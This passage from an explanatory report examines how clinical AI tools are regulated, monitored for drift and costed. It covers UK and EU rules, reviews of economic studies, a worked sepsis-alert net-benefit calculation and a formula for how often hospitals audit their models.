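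The standards cover risk management and don't set a minimum accuracy. An NHS trust could list "the model becomes less sensitive" as a hazard and plan quarterly audits to control it, but the trust decides how large the audits are.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates the devices themselves. Since June 2025, manufacturers selling in Great Britain have had stricter duties to collect evidence on how their devices perform in use and to report serious incidents. The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, in which companies work through difficult cases with the regulator. In September 2025, it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI.

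Manufacturers must already show that their devices perform as intended for their entire life, and the expert group that the MHRA convened on drift starts from that duty. In the group's consensus review, Rotalinti and colleagues propose judging drift by its speed, size, cause and effect on patients. Under this proposal, the mammography software update that tripled the AI's recall rate would call for immediate action, because the change was sudden, large and likely to send many healthy women for tests. A slow shift in calibration that hardly affected decisions could wait for the next planned update. The review is not legally binding, and it gives less detail on who should pay for the monitoring needed to measure these four things.

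The Royal College of Radiologists' 2026 guidance advises extra checks after changes to AI or scanner software. It is also professional advice, but it could still influence what employers and courts expect of a competent department.

### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale and correct faults. Most AI software used in diagnosis or treatment needs a safety report at least every two years, and higher-risk software needs one every year. Manufacturers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner if a patient has died. National authorities can restrict a device or take it off the market.

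The AI Act will require hospitals to monitor how their high-risk AI tools work, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and assign trained people to oversee the tools. If a hospital has reason to think a tool presents a risk, it will have to tell the supplier and the authorities and stop using it. A hospital that has not made clear who can switch a tool off would struggle to comply.

Six months is too short a time to keep logs for a model that predicts death within 180 days, because the hospital would delete the earliest logs just as their outcomes became complete.

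The Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the start date for AI in medical devices. The European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028 in November 2025, and in December 2025 it proposed removing medical devices from many of the Act's direct requirements. Hospitals don't yet have these duties in December 2026, whichever date applies.

### Who should pay

One argument for making vendors pay for the checks is that they know how their models work and are often the only ones able to repair them. Sharing the work with vendors would also avoid a lot of duplication, because a vendor could do the parts that are the same at every hospital once. If all 731 hospitals that were using the second Epic sepsis model in August 2025 spent 75 hours a year checking it, they would use almost 55,000 hours, which is a year's work for about 30 full-time staff.

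Vendors that monitored their own tools would have a financial interest in good results, and they usually don't know what happened to the patients. They would also pass much of the cost of monitoring on to hospitals through higher prices. That might still be fairer than the present arrangement, because a hospital could see the cost before it bought the tool.

Hospitals have the patient records, choose the threshold and control what staff do after an alert, so they will always have to do some of the checks themselves. But a hospital pays for all of its own monitoring and gets only part of the benefit. If it discovers a fault in a widely used model, hundreds of other hospitals benefit without paying anything. So each hospital has reason to check less than would be best for patients overall, and to hope that somebody else finds the fault.

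Medicare's trial of AI in prior authorisation, where an insurer decides whether to approve a treatment beforehand, gives some idea of what public checks can find. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share approved rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. In the trial's first three months, Medicare's administrators sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors. The public learned of these demands only after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records, which shows a weakness of government oversight. The AI decided coverage, not care, so the trial isn't evidence about clinical tools.

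### Whether checks should be compulsory

Supporters of compulsory checks argue that patients should not get less protection because their hospital is small. Independent hospitals monitor their models less than hospitals in larger systems do, and voluntary certificates will probably attract hospitals that are already good at monitoring.

The objection is that a fixed requirement costs a small hospital far more per patient. Checks costing $50,000 a year would add $2.50 per admission at a hospital with 20,000 admissions and $25 at one with 2,000. The smaller hospital might stop using AI, and its patients would lose any benefit the tools provided. That loss might be small for the first Epic sepsis model, which missed two-thirds of cases, but it could be large for software that lets one radiologist safely read most mammograms, especially where radiologists are scarce.

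Small hospitals would also struggle to meet a requirement that every hospital prove its models' accuracy. They can need more than a year to collect enough cases for one audit, and by then the vendor may have changed the model. Requiring them to contribute data to a shared check would therefore protect patients better than requiring them to run their own.

Paying each of the roughly 1,400 critical access hospitals in the US $50,000 a year would cost about $70 million, less than HTI-5 is supposed to save software developers. In return, the hospitals could send their results to a registry, check each day that their tools are running and name someone on every shift who can switch them off.

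## Weighing the benefits against the full cost

A clinical AI tool is worth keeping if its benefits exceed its full cost, including the cost of checking it. Most published economic studies conclude that medical AI meets this standard, but many leave out part of the cost, and few account for declines in the tool's performance.

### What the economic reviews found

*Technological Maturity and Cost-Effectiveness of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Godoy Junior, Boverhof and colleagues, 2026) examined 117 economic studies. Most reported savings or good value for money, but only 28% included implementation costs and 57% included operating costs. Monitoring and repair are operating costs, so at least 43% of the studies left them out. This is partly because 63% evaluated tools at an early stage (level 4 or 5 on a nine-level scale of readiness for clinical use), when no hospital had installed them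 and their upkeep could not yet be measured.

Radiology studies have the same gap. Nearly all of the 31 studies in a review funded by the European Commission found their tool cost-effective, but fewer than half counted the cost of adopting it. Lucy Gregory, the health economist who presented the review, said only two studies met a higher standard of evidence, according to AuntMinnieEurope. Only one tracked long-term outcomes, following patients for a median of 8.8 years. *The Health Economic Case for AI in Radiology* (2025), an earlier version of the review by Gregory, Zanca and colleagues, scored 24 studies on how well they reported their methods. Only a third got more than 70 points out of 100.

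El Arab and Al Moosa (2025), in *Systematic review of cost effectiveness and budget impact of artificial intelligence*, rated the methods more highly. The 19 studies they reviewed met 21 to 27 of the 28 items on a reporting checklist. But many omitted the cost of infrastructure, integration or maintenance, so a well-reported study can still have an incomplete budget. El Arab and Al Moosa conclude that the economic benefits may be overstated.

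Economists often measure health gains in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *The value for money of artificial intelligence-empowered precision medicine*, found that in 89% of main results AI either saved money or produced QALYs at an acceptable price. The median gain was only 0.006 QALYs per person, or about two days in full health. The median net benefit, which is the money value of the health gains minus costs, was $212 per person. In a quarter of the results the net benefit was $18 or less, so an omitted cost of $18 per patient would erase it.

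Van Kessel (2026), in *A systematic review of economic evidence of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, applied a stricter test and still reached a fairly favourable conclusion. Of 98 evaluations, 36% showed a clear economic preference for AI. This is far below 89%, partly because a tool that improves health at extra cost can be good value without being clearly preferred. The share was 44% among the 51 high-quality evaluations, which implies about 28% among the rest, so weak methods can't explain all of AI's good results.

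Van Kessel found that the evidence does not yet support claims that AI could save $200 billion to $360 billion a year in US healthcare, or €212 billion in Europe. Some national estimates are much smaller. In *Bayesian Analysis of AI-Driven Cost Savings*, Sarkar, Drovandi and Reddy (2026) estimated that AI in radiology, workflow and workforce management could save the UK $949 million a year, about 0.26% of its health spending. They did not deduct the cost of licences, integration, training or governance. About 62% of the total is workforce savings, which they interpret mainly as capacity for other care rather than automatic cash savings. The remaining savings come to about $357 million.

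### How the gaps bias the results

Leaving costs out of a study usually favours AI, because usual care does not need the integration, monitoring and repair that go uncounted. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy*, a review of AI in gastroenterology, lists staff training, software maintenance, cybersecurity and legal liability among the costs that studies often omit. Leaving out some benefits has the opposite effect. For example, a patient's quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) don't include the benefit of reduced exhaustion for the doctor.

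Most economic evaluations also assume that a test's performance stays constant over the period they cover, according to *Addressing the need for economic modelling*. The paper gives the example of a 2022 evaluation of AI for lung cancer screening, which took its accuracy figures from one study and held them constant for 20 years. That study found that AI outperformed radiologists on a patient's first scan but only matched them when they could look at earlier scans. Most scans in a long-running programme are repeat scans, so the evaluation probably overstated the benefit even if the AI's performance never drifted.

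El Arab and Al Moosa argue that assuming constant performance inflates the benefits because it ignores how AI systems learn over time. This seems backwards, since a constant estimate would be too low if a tool improved with use. The estimate is too high when the tool gets worse and nobody repairs it.

Another common assumption is that clinicians follow the AI's advice. Only 6 of the 50 datasets that Zhang and colleagues analysed allowed for clinicians who don't. An alert that nobody acts on still costs money to produce and check, but it doesn't help the patient.

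Cost-effectiveness results don't always depend on assuming constant accuracy. Lee and colleagues modelled an unchanging version of the Korean intensive care score, using its developer's price of about $890 per admission. They estimated that it would cost about $6,200 per QALY, well below their limit of $29,600. Lowering its sensitivity from 55% to 34% raised the cost only to about $9,300 per QALY. But both estimates depend on the reduction in deaths that they assumed.

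### Why models of breast screening disagree

Economic models of similar tools can reach opposite conclusions. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* (Hill and Roadevin, 2026) modelled breast screening in the UK using evidence from a large prospective trial. Replacing one human reader with AI saved £31 over the lifetime of each woman invited and added 0.00019 QALYs, or about 100 minutes in full health. Using AI alone saved about £160. At £20,000 per QALY, the health gain from replacing one reader is worth less than £4, so nearly all of the benefit is money saved.

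*Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* describes another model of UK breast screening, by Vargas-Palacios and colleagues. In one of the model's scenarios, AI was not cost-effective at any price per scan. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* reports that AI alone missed fewer cancers than two human readers (85 against 144), but gave 4,097 false positives and raised total costs by about S$1.35 million. Using AI to assist human readers was better value.

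These differences depend more on whose work the AI replaces and what happens to the women it flags than on the price of the software. A hospital that negotiates only the price per scan could therefore overlook most of the cost.

### A sepsis tool in Spain

Son Llàtzer hospital in Palma, Spain, closely resembles the hypothetical hospital in earlier sections. Before it installed its sepsis tool in 2019, it had about 21,000 admissions a year, 3.5% of which involved sepsis. The tool cost €200,000 to install and costs €100,000 a year to maintain, including monitoring and retraining.

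*Prospective economic evaluation of a predictive artificial intelligence model for sepsis* compared 6,168 patients with sepsis treated before the tool was introduced with 1,871 treated afterwards, leaving out the pandemic period. The share admitted to intensive care fell from 34.4% to 30.4%. The researchers estimated an average saving of about €1,801 per patient and projected a return of 528% over five years.

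The tool may not have caused all of this saving. Costs changed only modestly when the hospital installed it, and the larger decline came after the pandemic, more than three years later. The researchers valued hospital days at official daily rates, which they describe as an upper bound because many of a hospital's costs stay the same when a patient leaves early. They also assumed that accuracy stayed at 0.85 for all five years and did not count the time staff spent responding to alerts. Even so, on their figures, the tool would break even if it caused only about a sixth of the saving.

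### The sepsis example in money

The hypothetical hospital has 20,000 admissions a year, and its model produces 800 true alerts and 1,900 false ones. To calculate the net benefit, assume that:

- one true alert in ten changes the patient's care, and each change is worth $3,000;
- each false alert takes ten minutes of staff time at $100 an hour;
- the tool's fixed costs are $150,000 a year.

**Net benefit = value of changed care − cost of false alerts − fixed costs**

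The changes in care for 80 patients are worth $240,000. Checking 1,900 false alerts takes 317 hours and costs about $31,700. After all costs, the hospital's net benefit is about $58,000 a year. The table shows how the net benefit varies when one characteristic of the hospital or the model changes.

| | Value of changed care | Cost of false alerts | Fixed costs | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
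| Original example | $240,000 | $31,700 | $150,000 | $58,300 |
| Sensitivity falls to 70% | $210,000 | $31,700 | $150,000 | $28,300 |
| Sepsis becomes half as common | $120,000 | $32,500 | $150,000 | −$62,500 |
| A tenth as many admissions | $24,000 | $3,200 | $150,000 | −$129,200 |

Halving the number of sepsis cases reduces the financial return more than a ten-point drop in sensitivity does. The model recognises sepsis as well as before, but it has fewer cases to find. The smallest hospital loses the most because it pays the same fixed costs for a tenth of the benefit.

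If sepsis were half as common, an evaluation that left out $100,000 of the fixed costs would show a gain of $37,500 instead of a loss of $62,500. Assuming constant accuracy has a smaller effect in this example. If sensitivity fell by two percentage points a year from 80%, the true net benefit over five years would be about $232,000, but an evaluation that assumed sensitivity stayed at 80% would show $292,000.

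The next table shows how far each assumption could change, with the others held constant, before the net benefit reached zero.

| Assumption | Original example | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 61% |
| Share of patients with sepsis | 5% | 3.8% |
| Admissions a year | 20,000 | 14,400 |
| True alerts that change care | 10% | 7.6% |

The last assumption is the hardest to check, because a patient's record may show that antibiotics followed an alert but not whether the doctor would have ordered them anyway. If only one true alert in 20 changed care, the hospital would lose about $62,000 a year. More generally, LSE's *Health systems are pouring billions into AI* (2026) reports that the best evidence is for outcomes closest to the technology, such as documentation time saved, while effects on patients' health remain largely unmeasured.

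Real sepsis models would do worse under these assumptions. Researchers tested the second version of the Epic model at 60% sensitivity. At that sensitivity, with everything else as in the example, the hospital would roughly break even. With the first version's measured sensitivity of 33% and specificity of 83%, it would lose about $105,000 a year.

The calculation also favors the tool in some ways. It leaves out the staff time needed to check true alerts, which would cost another $13,300, and the harm from false alerts, including unnecessary antibiotics. If the $3,000 represents hospital days saved, not all of it would be a cash saving.

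A hospital that wants to replace these assumptions with its own figures should record its costs before it installs the tool. Anna Barnes, who runs an evaluation of AI in three cancer pathways at Guy's and St Thomas's in London, told a radiology conference, "You have to know how much you cost now." *CFOs struggle to prove AI's value* (Condon, 2026) reported Deloitte's finding that many health systems lack mature ways to attribute financial results to AI.

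### How often to check

Frequent audits cost more, but infrequent ones leave a faulty model in use for longer. A simple formula, similar to those that engineers use to schedule inspections, balances the two:

**Yearly cost = a/T + rhT/2**

Here a is the cost of one audit, T is the number of years between audits, r is the number of times a year the model drifts, and h is the yearly loss while it is degraded. The hospital does 1/T audits a year, so it spends a/T a year on them. Drift can begin at any point between two audits, so on average it lasts half the interval before anyone finds it. Each episode therefore causes an average loss of hT/2, and r episodes a year cause an average yearly loss of rhT/2.

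Lengthening the interval lowers the first cost and raises the second. The total is lowest where a small change in T makes no difference to it, which means that its derivative is zero:

**−a/T² + rh/2 = 0, so T = √(2a/(rh))**

Suppose an audit costs $10,000 (a), the model drifts once every two years (r = 0.5), and each episode lowers sensitivity from 80% to 70%, which costs $30,000 a year (h). The interval between audits, T, is then √(2a/(rh)) = √(20,000/15,000), or 1.15 years, so the hospital should audit the model about every 14 months.

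| Time between audits | Yearly cost of audits | Yearly loss from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $40,000 | $1,875 | $41,875 |
| 6 months | $20,000 | $3,750 | $23,750 |
| 12 months | $10,000 | $7,500 | $17,500 |
| 14 months | $8,571 | $8,750 | $17,321 |
| 24 months | $5,000 | $15,000 | $20,000 |

The total hardly changes near the minimum, so the hospital could audit once a year for less than $200 extra. This is useful because nobody knows r precisely. The square root also limits the effect of a bad estimate of r. If the model drifted four times as often as expected, the best interval would only halve, to about seven months.

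The financial case for auditing this model is weak. If the hospital never checked it and sensitivity stayed at 70% after the first drift, the loss would average about $19,000 a year over five years, only slightly more than the cost of auditing every 14 months. Even at 70% sensitivity, the tool would bring in more than it cost.

The loss h should include only what the hospital could recover by acting on an audit. When sepsis becomes half as common, the net benefit falls by about $121,000, but repairing the model can't recover that benefit because there are fewer cases to catch. At best, the hospital could turn off the tool and avoid the $62,500 loss, so h should be $62,500. The best interval between audits would then be just under ten months.

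### Limits of the formula

The formula assumes that an audit always detects drift. The audit of 109 sepsis cases described earlier misses a real fall to 70% one time in five, and the fault then continues until at least the next audit. Allowing for this shortens the best interval between audits from 14 months to about 11.

It also assumes that the hospital repairs the model immediately. If a vendor took three months to fix each fault, the delay would cost another $3,750 a year on average. More frequent audits would not reduce this cost, but a better contract might.

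The third assumption is that drift is rare enough within an interval that episodes don't overlap. This holds only loosely in the example, where the chance of at least one episode in 14 months is about 44%. If a second episode did no further damage while the first continued, the best interval would be closer to 18 months.

Drift can start with a change the hospital knows about, such as a software update or a new laboratory test. The hospital should check the model then rather than wait for the next scheduled audit.

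### When patients could be seriously harmed

So far, h has included only money. If sensitivity falls to 70%, the model misses 100 more sepsis cases a year. Since one true alert in ten changes care, about ten patients a year would lose a benefit. If one of them dies as a result, and the hospital values preventing a death at $1 million, the loss rises to about $1.03 million a year and the best interval falls from 14 months to about ten weeks.

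The hospital has to apply the same value when it calculates the tool's benefits. If changing care for ten patients prevents one death, a model that works properly prevents eight deaths a year. This makes both keeping the tool and checking it often much more valuable.

If each death is valued at $10 million, which is closer to the values that US government agencies use, the hospital should audit about every three weeks. But it would take nearly six weeks to see the 109 sepsis cases that each audit requires, so a control chart would suit this hospital better than periodic audits.

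Some hospitals will not want to put a price on a death. They could instead limit the number of patients who lose a benefit before staff find the fault. In this example, if the hospital audited every 14 months, about six patients would lose a benefit, on average, each time the model drifted. To keep the average to one, the hospital would have to audit about every ten weeks.

### Why small hospitals should share audits

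A hospital with 2,000 admissions a year loses $3,000 a year rather than $30,000 when its model's sensitivity falls to 70%. If an audit still costs $10,000, the formula gives an interval of about 3.7 years. But a faulty model poses the same risk to each patient there as at the larger hospital, and that risk would last about three times as long.

If ten such hospitals shared each audit, each would pay $1,000 and the best interval between audits would fall back to 14 months. Each hospital's yearly cost from audits and undetected drift would drop from about $5,500 to $1,700. Together, the hospitals would also collect enough sepsis cases for each audit much sooner.

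Sharing works only for faults that affect all the hospitals, so each would still need its own daily checks.

Shared audits alone would not make the sepsis tool worthwhile for these hospitals. Each gets about $20,800 a year from it after paying for false alerts, so the tool's fixed costs would have to fall from $150,000 to below $20,800. The hospitals would probably have to share the integration, staff and licence as well.

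### When to drop a tool

A hospital should drop a tool if doing so would save more than the tool is worth. The savings don't include money already spent on installation or shared costs that would continue anyway. When sepsis becomes half as common, the model in the example is still worth $87,500 a year before fixed costs. If $70,000 of the $150,000 in fixed costs pays for a monitoring system that other models also use, dropping this model would save only $80,000. The hospital should keep it, even though the accounts show a $62,500 loss on it.

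Whether a tool is worth keeping could change when its licence comes up for renewal or the model needs an expensive repair. The hospital should also consider whether a change is temporary, because one year with few sepsis cases may not justify the cost of removing the tool and reinstalling it later.

A tool with a positive net benefit may still be worth replacing. Suppose a simple rule based on vital signs had a sensitivity of only 60%, the same specificity as the model and fixed costs of $30,000 a year. Its net benefit would be about $118,000, twice the model's. Economic studies that compare AI only with usual care can miss such an alternative. Zhang and colleagues found that AI's estimated net benefit was $665 per person lower when researchers compared it with the best alternative.

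Hospitals should judge a tool on more than money. If a model works badly for patients on dialysis, its benefit to other patients does not justify continuing to use it for those on dialysis. The hospital can restrict the tool to the patients for whom it works, if staff can reliably identify them. If a fault could kill patients and the hospital can't detect it in time, the hospital should switch the tool off until it can. This applies even if the expected net benefit is positive, because that estimate relies on an accuracy figure the hospital can't confirm.
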